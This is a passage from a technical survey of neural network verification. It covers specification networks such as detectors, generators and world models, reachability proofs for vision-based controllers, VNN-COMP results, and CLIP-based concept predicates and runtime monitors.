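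For the toy property, the triangle relaxation shows that the detector can fire only if x1 + x2 ≥ 1. A solver that stops there gets the bound of 0.6 and has to split. It can instead add this inequality to the query and recompute the detector's bounds. The neuron's input, x1 + x2 − 1, can then no longer be negative, so the neuron is stable and its output equals its input. After this second round of tightening, firing requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and f is at least 1.1, so the solver doesn't need to split.

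The solver can also start from the other half of the violation. If the controller doesn't brake, then f < 1. f is at least x1 + x2 − 0.4, so x1 + x2 < 1.4. The detector's output is then below 0.4, so it can't fire. This proves the property in one round. The better starting condition depends on the networks, and a solver can alternate between the two.

Some leading tools already use related methods. CORA's developers describe a procedure that repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs and uses the enclosure to refine the search region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a similar description from the α,β-CROWN team. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, removes parts of the region that can't contain a counterexample and uses what is left to tighten the bounds inside the network. The team reports that it cut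 both problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a controlled system, much like an energy, and the system settles down if that number keeps falling. The competition has a benchmark on such functions for a small drone, with queries similar in form to the stop-sign property. Each query covers only states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so the output of a trained function determines where the requirement applies. However, the model has only 275 parameters and six inputs, so the developers' figure of more than half doesn't show how well clipping would work with a detector that takes images as input.

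Images are particularly difficult for this approach. Suppose the detector fires on a picture with a sign on the left and on another with a sign on the right. If the solver describes the preimage by linear inequalities, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 1, every inequality that holds for both pictures also holds for a half-and-half blend of them. The description therefore includes the blend, even if the detector doesn't fire on it. With signs of every position and size, the description may include so many unwanted images that it excludes little of the original region. In that case, the solver has to split the region or the neurons and compute a separate description for each part.

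### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Verification of single networks has become much faster. When researchers first checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, each query took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries.

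The table compares some of the benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues give detailed results. The last column shows how many queries the best tool settled.

| Benchmark | Networks in the query | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | One | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA, small images | One | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, small colour images | One | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
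| Safety certificates | Certificate, controller and model of the system, merged | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Image generation | Generator and discriminator, merged | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

In these results, merged networks are no harder to verify than single ones. But the merged networks all have at most six inputs, and the CIFAR-100 queries were chosen to be difficult. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, removed the queries that a basic method could prove. Although their networks are tiny, the safety certificates are the most encouraging comparison for specification networks, because their properties must hold over a whole bounded state space and not just near one example.

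The image queries, by contrast, typically ask whether a classification stays the same under small changes to one picture. Most neurons keep the same state under such changes. A stop-sign property needs a detector only if the region contains images with and without signs, and across a region that large, many more neurons in both networks can change state. A solver that can verify a network with millions of parameters near one photograph may therefore fail on much smaller networks if the region covers every possible image.

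Some training methods make networks easier to verify by limiting how far small input changes can spread through them. An engineer could train the detector this way as well as the controller, but the detector would then be less accurate and describe stop signs less well. In one benchmark built from networks trained this way, the most accurate model for small colour images classified 85.37% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 60.28% at the smaller of two perturbation sizes. At the larger size, no model exceeded 57.74% accuracy. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 queries remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

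In the 2026 competition, the "isomorphic" and "monotonic" ACAS Xu benchmarks are the most likely examples of unmerged queries with several networks. Together they have 100 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these benchmarks, but the extended track's overall scores give some indication of how the tools did.

The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum of 600 points on the track's six benchmarks, so no tool did better on any of them. CORA entered only the track's two ACAS Xu benchmarks and earned 158 points, an average of 79% of α,β-CROWN's result, so at least two tools can solve such queries. How many of the 100 queries α,β-CROWN settled can't be determined from these relative scores.

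If the names are accurate, these are also the cases in which similarity between the networks helps most. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe pairs an image detector with a separately trained controller on the same picture.

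## What changes when a neural network defines which inputs are checked?

The image-generation queries in the 2026 competition had only five inputs, which probably kept them manageable. An engineer can also express other image properties in terms of a few inputs by using a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an image. The solver then searches over z, so it checks only images of the form x = G(z). The autoencoder in property P2 of 2022 instead acts as a filter. The solver searches over all images x, but the property applies only to those that the autoencoder reproduces well.

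### Filters and generators

For a filter h, a generator G and a requirement P on the checked network f, the two designs are:

- Filter: for every x, if d(x, h(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)).
- Generator: for every z in Z, P(G(z), f(G(z))).

Z is the permitted range of the latent variables. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into latent variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. The whole autoencoder can act as a filter, and the decoder alone can act as a generator.

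The two designs don't cover the same images. In the two-pixel case, suppose the encoder computes the average brightness s and the decoder outputs (s, s). The largest error in either pixel is then |x1 − x2|/2. With ε = 0.05, the filter admits every image whose pixels differ by at most 0.1, a strip covering 19% of the square. The decoder produces only the images on the diagonal, a line with no area.

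Suppose the toy controller, f(x) = ReLU(x1 − 0.2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.2), must output 0 on every image with an average brightness of at most 0.2. This holds on the diagonal, because both pixels equal the average there and so neither exceeds 0.2. It fails in the strip, because the image (0.25, 0.15) has an average of 0.2 and passes the filter, but f outputs 0.05. A verifier would therefore prove the property if the generator defines the inputs and refute it if the filter does.

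The engineer can recover the missing images by allowing each pixel to deviate from the generated image by up to ε. If z covers every code the encoder can output, this version includes all the images the filter admits, since each differs from its reconstruction by at most ε. But the query then needs an extra variable for every pixel, so it no longer has few inputs.

The designs also give the solver different problems. A filter takes the same input as the checked network, while a generator feeds its output into that network, and chaining the two can loosen the solver's bounds. However, the generator has few enough inputs for the solver to split their ranges, since halving the range of each of five latent variables gives only 32 pieces. A filter that is too strict may also admit no images, which would make the property vacuously true, while a generator outputs an image for every z.

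### Searching a learned distribution

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, attach a trained generator to the front of the checked network and rewrite the property in terms of the generator's latent variables, so existing verifiers can check it without modification. For the generator, Toledo and colleagues mostly use the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). VAE training pushes the latent variables towards a standard normal distribution, and the solver searches a box where each variable lies between −c and c.

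The paper's figure of 99.99994% coverage for c = 5 is correct for a single latent variable. With ten, the set of points within a distance of 5 from the centre contains about 99.5% of the distribution, and the box around that set contains about 99.9994%. These percentages measure coverage of the latent distribution, not of real images. If the decoder never learned to generate sandals, the checked inputs will not include them, however large c is.

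The study used seven verification and attack tools and 93 generators to check two networks, a clothing classifier and a drone controller. The clothing properties compare scores, as the appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* explains. For example, if the classifier recognises a sneaker, its sneaker score must be closer to its sandal score than to its shirt score. With generators attached, the tools returned counterexamples that were much more representative of the data, both visually and by standard similarity measures. They also found fewer violations of the clothing properties, according to *ASE21 DFV Appendix*. The verifiers could prove some properties over the learned distribution, but Toledo and colleagues describe scaling as challenging.

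This is better evidence than the few selected pictures from 2022 because it includes measurements. However, one of them, how well a VAE reconstructs the counterexample, may favour images that a VAE generated.

According to Toledo and colleagues, generative adversarial networks (GANs) tend to produce sharp images but miss parts of the distribution, while VAEs cover more of it but produce blurry images. Using a GAN as the generator therefore weakens a proof, because the proof doesn't cover the missing parts, and using a VAE makes counterexamples less convincing because they are blurry.

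*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) avoids omissions by using a flow, an invertible network with as many latent variables as pixels. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, and outputs a and b + m(a), where m is a small network. Subtracting m(a) undoes the step. Every possible image therefore has exactly one latent code, and the flow estimates how typical the image is. An engineer can restrict the search to, for example, the most typical 1% of the distribution. With suitable latent variables, this is the set of codes where |z₁| + ... + |zₙ| ≤ r for some r.

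This control requires more input variables. In the tests, digit images of 10 by 10 pixels needed 100 latent variables. Abu Zaid and colleagues tried to prove that a classifier correctly labels every zero from the flow within only part of the most typical 1%. As they enlarged this part, Marabou reached its time limit of 200 seconds on a region that ERAN, a verifier that propagates approximations, handled within 20 milliseconds. Even a proof for the full 1% would not cover the other 99% of zeros, as estimated by the flow.

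*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) also uses an invertible network, but as an encoder, so that the verification result does not depend on how well a decoder reconstructs images. The tests focus on changes in pose and other visual attributes.

### Fog, blur and rotation around one photograph

A generator can also describe realistic changes to a particular image. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a VAE for each type of change, such as fog or rotation. Its generator takes a photograph and latent variables z and outputs a changed version of the photograph. The property is that the classifier gives the right answer on the output for every z of size at most δ. This is ordinary robustness, except that the region contains foggy or rotated versions of the photograph instead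 of images with small changes in each pixel.

Their generators end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which turns any number v into a brightness between 0 and 1. Each output value has its own sigmoid, so a digit needs 784 and a small colour picture needs 3,072. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid is curved, so no number of splits makes a linear description exact.

Wu and colleagues therefore refine the approximation only where necessary. They first bound each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the solver finds no counterexample under these bounds, it has proved the property. If it finds one, the method checks whether each sigmoid's output in the counterexample is correct for its input. If they all are, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the method adds tighter bounds that exclude it and runs the solver again.

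Suppose v lies between 0 and 4 for one pixel, where the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The lower line joins these two endpoints and is at 0.74 when v = 2. The solver may then return a false counterexample with v = 2 and a brightness of 0.75, although the true brightness is 0.88. The refinement replaces the lower line with two segments that meet at the true point, (2, 0.88). These segments still lie below the curve but exclude the false value. The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

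In tests with shear on digits and fog on colour pictures, refinement increased the largest provable δ by about 5 to 13% compared with the same solver without refinement. The average running time was 2 to 18 times as long, partly because the queries covered larger changes. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method proved robust for classifiers with standard training.

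| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Colour pictures | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Colour pictures | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows don't show whether fog is more dangerous than blur. The generator multiplies z by a spread that depends on the photograph and the type of change, so the same δ can stand for changes of very different sizes.

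Adding images from a learned model of the change to the classifier's training data can raise these numbers. On digits, it raised the certified share at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. An engineer who uses the same generator for training and verification should be cautious with such a result, because neither step covers the images that the generator misses. Marabou's developers later entered queries of this type, with shear on digits, as a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

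### A generator in place of a camera

A conditional generator also takes facts about the scene as inputs. The engineer specifies these facts and the generator produces the images, so the query needs no detector. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway at 5 metres per second.

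The controller receives an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ, and steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues trained a GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200-metre stretch of runway. Its generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are meant to capture variation such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller reduces the number of inputs from 128 to 4.

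The first generator was a convolutional network, which few verifiers could handle at the time, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because values outside the narrower range often produced images with visible faults.

Safety on the runway depends on a whole sequence of images and steering commands, so the check has to follow the aircraft over time. If sₖ is the aircraft's state at step k, C is the controller and D describes the aircraft's motion, then

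sₖ₊₁ = D(sₖ, C(G(sₖ, zₖ))).

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible states into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering commands over all the images the generator can produce for that cell. They used these limits and the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, then repeated the calculation from those cells.

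They proved that the aircraft, starting anywhere on the runway, stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. When the heading error started at up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. These proofs cover only the generator's images, and the wing camera might record others.

### How rounding to cells adds up

The calculation loses precision because it treats the state and the steering command as independent within a cell, and because it enlarges the result to whole cells after each step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), separates these two errors and reduces both.

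The effect occurs even without images. Suppose an aircraft is between 0.6 and 0.7 metres from the centre line, and at each step the controller moves it back by 40% of its current distance, so its true distance becomes 60% of what it was. Each cell is 0.1 metres wide and includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Method | Range after step 1 | Range after step 2 | Cells reached at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
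| Position and correction as separate intervals | 0.32 to 0.46, rounded to 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.34 | 3 |
| Each step computed exactly, then rounded | 0.36 to 0.42, rounded to 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 2 |
| Two steps computed together | 0.36 to 0.42, not rounded | 0.216 to 0.252 | 1 |

With separate intervals, an aircraft 0.7 metres away can make the correction meant for 0.6 metres. Cai and colleagues avoid this by composing the generator, controller and motion, so that the verifier processes them together and tracks how they depend on one another. To round less often, they unroll the loop, joining several time steps into one large network. Each extra step adds another copy of the generator and controller and a new set of latent variables.

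On the runway, they first added the motion equations to the network as an extra layer. α,β-CROWN failed on this combined network because its initial bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent in the equations could be infinite. They then used nnenum, which computes the exact output set of a ReLU network, and approximated the motion separately. After two steps from one cell, the original method reached 55 cells, composition reached 40, and composition with two unrolled steps reached 25. Once the sets stopped changing, they contained 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively.

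Rounding causes more trouble in the other case, a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The distance cells are 0.6 metres wide, but a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 0.015 metres in one 0.05-second time step. A car near the edge of a cell may cross into the next one, and the calculation then assumes that it could be anywhere in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, a car that was almost 60 metres away appears to reach the obstacle, although at that speed it could have travelled only about 1.5 metres.

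With one step per query, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 starting cells safe for their convolutional controller. Queries covering more steps helped considerably.

| Steps per query | Latent variables | Cells proved safe, convolutional controller | Cells proved safe, transformer controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 8 | 384 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 12 | 2,669 | 5,707 |

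With the convolutional controller, 38.7% of the cells remained unresolved at three steps, and simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. Unrolling further became impractical because the networks were too large. Cai and colleagues also lowered the control frequency from 20 updates per second to 5, so that the car moves further between roundings. Only 3.5% of the cells then remained unresolved, although simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells. These proofs apply only to the car with slower updates.

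The proofs also cover little visual variation, because each of the four latent variables could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If training drew them from a standard normal distribution, all four would fall within this range in about four of every billion draws. Cai and colleagues say that extending the work to wider ranges and more latent variables needs better scalability.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

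Some recent work replaces GANs with world models, networks that learn to predict what a system will observe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses one that produces a single image for each state. This image need not match the camera image pixel by pixel, as long as the controller responds to both in nearly the same way. This allows a simpler world model but ties it to one controller. Because each state has only one image, the check ignores changes in lighting or weather.

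*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores this variation. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. In a GAN, a latent range such as −0.01 to 0.01 has no clear physical meaning. The state determines where things appear in the image, and the latent variables change the image's appearance by rescaling and shifting whole channels of numbers. Akinwande et al. train the model on simulated camera images without adapting it to the controller. It reproduced held-out images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

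Their verification procedure first runs simulations to find crashes, then computes forward from the remaining cells. If that fails, it refines the bounds, unrolls several steps, or works backwards from the unsafe states. On the greyscale braking task, it resolved every cell, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues left open. This test still used a GAN, so the improvement came from the procedure rather than the world model. On the colour version, for which nobody had reported verification results, the world model and the new procedure together resolved over 80% of the state space. In both results, the resolved cells include those from which the procedure found a crash.

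During verification, the latent variables can take new values at every time step, although Akinwande and colleagues kept them constant within each training run. A proof therefore also covers lighting that changes abruptly from one image to the next. But a counterexample may depend on such changes and never occur on a real road.

### Images that the generator cannot produce

The main objection to generators is that they may omit real images. If the controller fails only on those images, the verifier can still prove the property. A filter may reject the same images, but it does admit images that differ slightly from its reconstructions.

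Katz and colleagues measure these omissions. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. They then report the share of training images that lie within a given distance of their closest match. This measure showed that one generator had missed large parts of the centre-line dashes. It can't detect conditions that are also missing from the training images, which came from a single stretch of runway in a simulator. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The controller may also respond differently to two images that are only a small pixel distance apart.

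Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality, but note that a person can inspect a counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Inspection can reveal unrealistic images, but not images the generator fails to produce, because those never appear as counterexamples. The paper also cites earlier theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions on training, a VAE can with high probability produce an image close to the real changed one. Because the two images still differ, a proof about the real image would have to cover a margin around the generated one, which requires extra variables. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with pixel noise as future work.

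Cai and colleagues concede that safety with a GAN doesn't guarantee safety in the real world and present the method as an addition to simulation and testing. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that testing with learned distributions finds more meaningful faults but can't give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

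An engineer who knows the surroundings exactly can avoid learned generators. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divide a given three-dimensional scene into regions within which the camera captures identical images. They tested this on a model of a drone that follows a road. The method has no learned distribution that could omit images, but it requires a complete geometric model of the scene, which Katz and colleagues consider unavailable in many complicated real environments.

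## Can a vision-language model supply the predicates?

For the properties described so far, engineers had to train a specification network for each condition, such as a detector for stop signs or a generator for fog. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, an existing network that can handle many conditions an engineer can describe in words. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned images makes the embedding of an image similar to that of its caption. An engineer can therefore type "wheels" and measure how well the word fits an image, without labelling any pictures of wheels.

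### Properties about concepts

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic predicates. The strength predicate con₁ > con₂ is true of an image if the first concept is more strongly present than the second. The predicate predict(c) is true if the checked network, an image classifier, gives class c the highest score. The main example is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears.

In words, if the model predicts truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears. The property tests whether the classifier's prediction has a sensible basis. The concepts appear in the consequent, unlike the stop-sign detector, which was in the antecedent.

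Con_spec also has a shorthand for presence, hasCon(con), which is true if con is stronger than every other concept on the engineer's list. This definition fails when a property needs two concepts to be present. One example from Mangal and colleagues requires "truck" or "car" for any image with hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) but not hasCon(ears). Under the literal definition, metallic must be stronger than wheels and wheels stronger than metallic, so the antecedent is never true. In practice, Mangal and colleagues avoid this by comparing a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image.

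hasCon compares concepts with each other and sets no minimum strength. On a photograph of a blank wall, one of the listed concepts still scores highest. A property that starts with hasCon(stop sign) could therefore apply to images without a stop sign. Mangal and colleagues write that solvers can also handle properties with hasCon in the antecedent, such as hasCon(ears) → not predict(truck), but they report no results for these properties.

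### From a word to a direction

To represent a concept, Mangal and colleagues insert its name into about 70 caption templates, from "a blurry photo of a ..." to "a photo containing a ... object". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the average of these embeddings is the concept's direction q. The strength of the concept in an image with embedding z is the cosine similarity

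cos(z, q) = (z · q) / (|z| |q|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "wheels" at (1, 0) and "ears" at (0, 1). An image at (0.9, 0.7) would have a similarity of 0.79 to wheels and 0.61 to ears, so wheels > ears would be true.

This measures concepts in CLIP's embedding of the image, but the network to be analysed is a different one. Mangal and colleagues split that network, a classifier, into an encoder, which turns pixels into an internal representation w, and a head, which turns w into class scores. They then fit a matrix M and a vector d to minimise the average squared distance, over the training images, between Mw + d and CLIP's embedding of the same image.

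Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) introduced the map in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They found that a single linear layer can translate surprisingly well between the representations of quite different vision models. Researchers still fit this kind of map, for example to explain single predictions in words (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, 2025).

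The map makes the verification query much smaller. If the strength predicate used CLIP's image encoder, the solver would have to encode two large networks that share only their input pixels. With the map, the class scores and the concept strengths both depend on w alone. Mangal and colleagues prove that a property holds for a set of images exactly when it holds for the head on the representations of those images, so the solver needs neither image encoder. CLIP's text encoder runs before the query, which makes the concept directions constants. The query includes only one linear layer from the specification network, and that layer's output approximates the output of CLIP's image encoder.

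### A query without ReLUs

The checked network in the experiments was ResNet18, an image classifier whose representation w also has 512 numbers. Its head is a single linear layer with ten outputs. The query for the truck property is:

- Region: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each of the 512 numbers
- Prediction: truck scores at least as high as each of the other nine classes
- Map: z = Mw + d
- Violation: z · q_ears / |q_ears| > z · q_wheels / |q_wheels| + ε

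Cosine similarity divides by the length of z, so it isn't linear. But both sides of the comparison divide by the same length, so it cancels, and every remaining constraint is linear. The solver SCIP searches for the largest possible ε, which measures how badly the property can fail. This took at most a few seconds per property because there were no ReLUs to split. A head with several layers would reintroduce ReLUs.

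The theorem applies to the representations that real images produce, but nobody has a formula for that set. Mangal and colleagues approximate it with boxes. For each of the 512 numbers in a representation, they take the smallest and largest values across a group of images.

In the two-number example, suppose that the map leaves w unchanged and the classifier predicts truck whenever 2w₁ ≥ w₂. Suppose also that two truck photographs have the representations (0.9, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.2), so wheels are stronger than ears in both. The smallest box around them also contains (0.5, 0.7), which combines the first number of one photograph with the second number of the other. The classifier predicts truck there too, but ears are stronger by 0.2. The solver reports this point as a counterexample even if no image produces it. A new truck photograph may also lie outside the box, in which case a proof for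 the box doesn't cover it.

### Results on RIVAL10

The images came from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. CLIP, which chose the class whose captions best matched the image, reached 98.79%. The map between the two models accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of the test images (R² = 0.786).

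Mangal and colleagues treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For trucks, six attributes are relevant (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve are not. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 predicates, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes together give 522 predicates.

Before verifying anything, they tested whether the predicates make sense by measuring the share of the class's test images on which each one holds. Most shares were high, except for truck predicates with "text". The map gave results similar to those from CLIP's own image encoder. For verification, they kept only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. In their experiment on CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 predicates for trucks and 32 predicates for cars.

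For ResNet18, they tried three ways of choosing regions. The first uses a box for each class that covers all images the classifier assigns to that class. The second uses a box that covers only the correctly assigned images. The third groups images by patterns of neuron activity, which gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The solver found violations in the two large boxes. Three of the 21 smaller boxes had none, but each of those three contained only a single representation, so running the network would have given the same answer without a solver. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions and compare proofs for such regions to local robustness.

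The violations were smaller in the second box than in the first. Mangal and colleagues expected this, since a classifier that answers correctly should also satisfy more of the properties. But the second box lies inside the first, so its largest violation could not have been larger than the first's, whatever the classifier had learned.

Large regions also fail for a geometric reason. The prediction depends only on the nine differences between truck's score and the other scores, so the 512 numbers can change in at least 503 independent directions without changing those differences. If the balance between wheels and ears changes along even one of these directions, the property must fail somewhere, unless the box ends first. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends heavily on how tight the box is.

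The experiment on CLIP itself used boxes around each class's average embedding, in which each coordinate could deviate by up to 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample to every property at all three sizes. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. Because the length of z no longer appears in the query, these values aren't differences between cosine similarities, which can't exceed 2.

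Mangal and colleagues intended these boxes to contain many real images. To check this, they used a diffusion model to generate pictures from the average embedding for cars, which had recognisable car features. This tests only the centre of the box. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, even the largest box would contain only about four in every hundred billion embeddings. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, so the share is probably higher, but the boxes may still exclude most real images and include points that no image produces.

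### Whether "wheels" means wheels

The statistical test shows that "wheels" usually scores higher than "ears" on pictures of trucks. It would give the same result if the direction for "wheels" indicated only that the picture shows a vehicle, whether or not any wheels were visible. The 70% threshold makes this hard to notice, because up to 30% of a class's images may lack the attribute while the predicate is still supposed to hold on all of them.

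*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests the distinction by comparing CLIP's scores for a part, such as a beak or a paw, on images of one class with and without that part, and on images of another class that never has it. The failure rate is how often, within the same class, images without the part score higher on average than images with it.

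| Images | Part present | Part absent, same class | Part absent, other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| Everyday objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |

The score depends much more on the class than on the part. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test strength predicates or RIVAL10, although their everyday objects also come from ImageNet. If "wheels" behaves the same way, the truck property means little more than that images classified as trucks have truck-like representations.

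The map adds a second problem, because the predicate is computed from the checked network's own representation. Mangal and colleagues show a picture of a plane that ResNet18 misclassifies as a ship. CLIP recognises the plane from the pixels, but it also classifies the picture as a ship when it receives ResNet18's representation through the map. This dependence is useful for explaining a decision, since the predicates describe what the classifier has encoded, but it is a serious weakness for a safety property because the specification inherits the encoder's mistakes. Xie and colleagues recommended separate training to avoid such shared errors.

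*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows how common such mistakes are. Hu and colleagues examined 145 test images that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. In 61 cases, CLIP gave the wrong class when it received ResNet18's representation through the map, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder. In the other 84, CLIP still gave the right class, so they attributed the error to the head. They also attacked the images with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes, which reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero, and attributed 93% of the resulting errors to the encoder. When an attack made ResNet18 misclassify other objects as trucks, most of the predicates relevant to trucks were true. A property like "if truck, then wheels > ears" can therefore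 hold for an image misclassified as a truck.

### Evaluating the predicates on single images

Mangal and colleagues suggested checking the predicates at run time, which removes the need for a region. Hu and colleagues tried this with the same classifier, concepts and type of map. For each new image, their monitor compares all 18 concepts in pairs and records the results in a grid of 324 cells. The ranking of the 18 scores determines the whole grid, so the grid holds no more information than the ranking. CLIP doesn't have to run, because the concept directions are already known and the map is a single layer.

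The monitor then compares the grid with two summaries for the predicted class, one from normal images and one from faulty ones. It raises a warning if the grid more closely resembles the summary from faulty images. Hu and colleagues built the summaries from three quarters of the test images and evaluated the monitor on the rest.

| Type of fault | Faulty images flagged | Normal images passed |
|---|---|---|
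| PGD attack, change per pixel limited | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD attack, total change limited | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Misclassification without an attack | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The 9.7% is less worrying than it looks because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those attacked images correctly. The misclassification result in the last row is a weaker one. Hu and colleagues claim in their introduction that detection accuracy is about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications, but their overall figure for misclassifications is 16.3%. Their figures for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, and the overall rate can't be lower than every class's rate if both cover the same images. They attribute the low overall figure to the small number of misclassified images in the data, but that doesn't resolve the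 contradiction.

The evaluation set contained only about 41 misclassified images and roughly 1,200 correctly classified ones. If the overall figures are right, the monitor gave about 7 justified warnings and 59 false ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset. They also found that their version of CLIP was only 14.8% accurate under changes in brightness, which would matter for a camera used outdoors.

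### From comparing concepts to erasing them

Later work with CLIP has focused on explanation rather than proofs over regions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) maps individual neurons into the space of a model such as CLIP, for example to check whether a melanoma classifier follows the ABCDE rule for diagnosis.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace the strength predicate with a causal test. They remove concepts from an image's representation and observe whether the prediction changes. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are removed, such as "harbour" for a ship. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction.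 This tests more directly whether the model predicts for the right reasons, because a truck's representation can contain more of "wheels" than of "ears" even if the head uses neither.

CLIP places images and texts in separate parts of its embedding space. To correct for this, they subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, before comparing them. This can change which of two concepts is closer to an image, so whether a strength predicate is true may depend on the preprocessing.

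A vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts has too many combinations to test them all, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, a single run of the head can show whether a set of concepts preserves the prediction. When they tested the assumption on sets that had passed this check, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and class. The guarantee that such a set is sufficient, whatever happens to the other concepts, is therefore only approximate.

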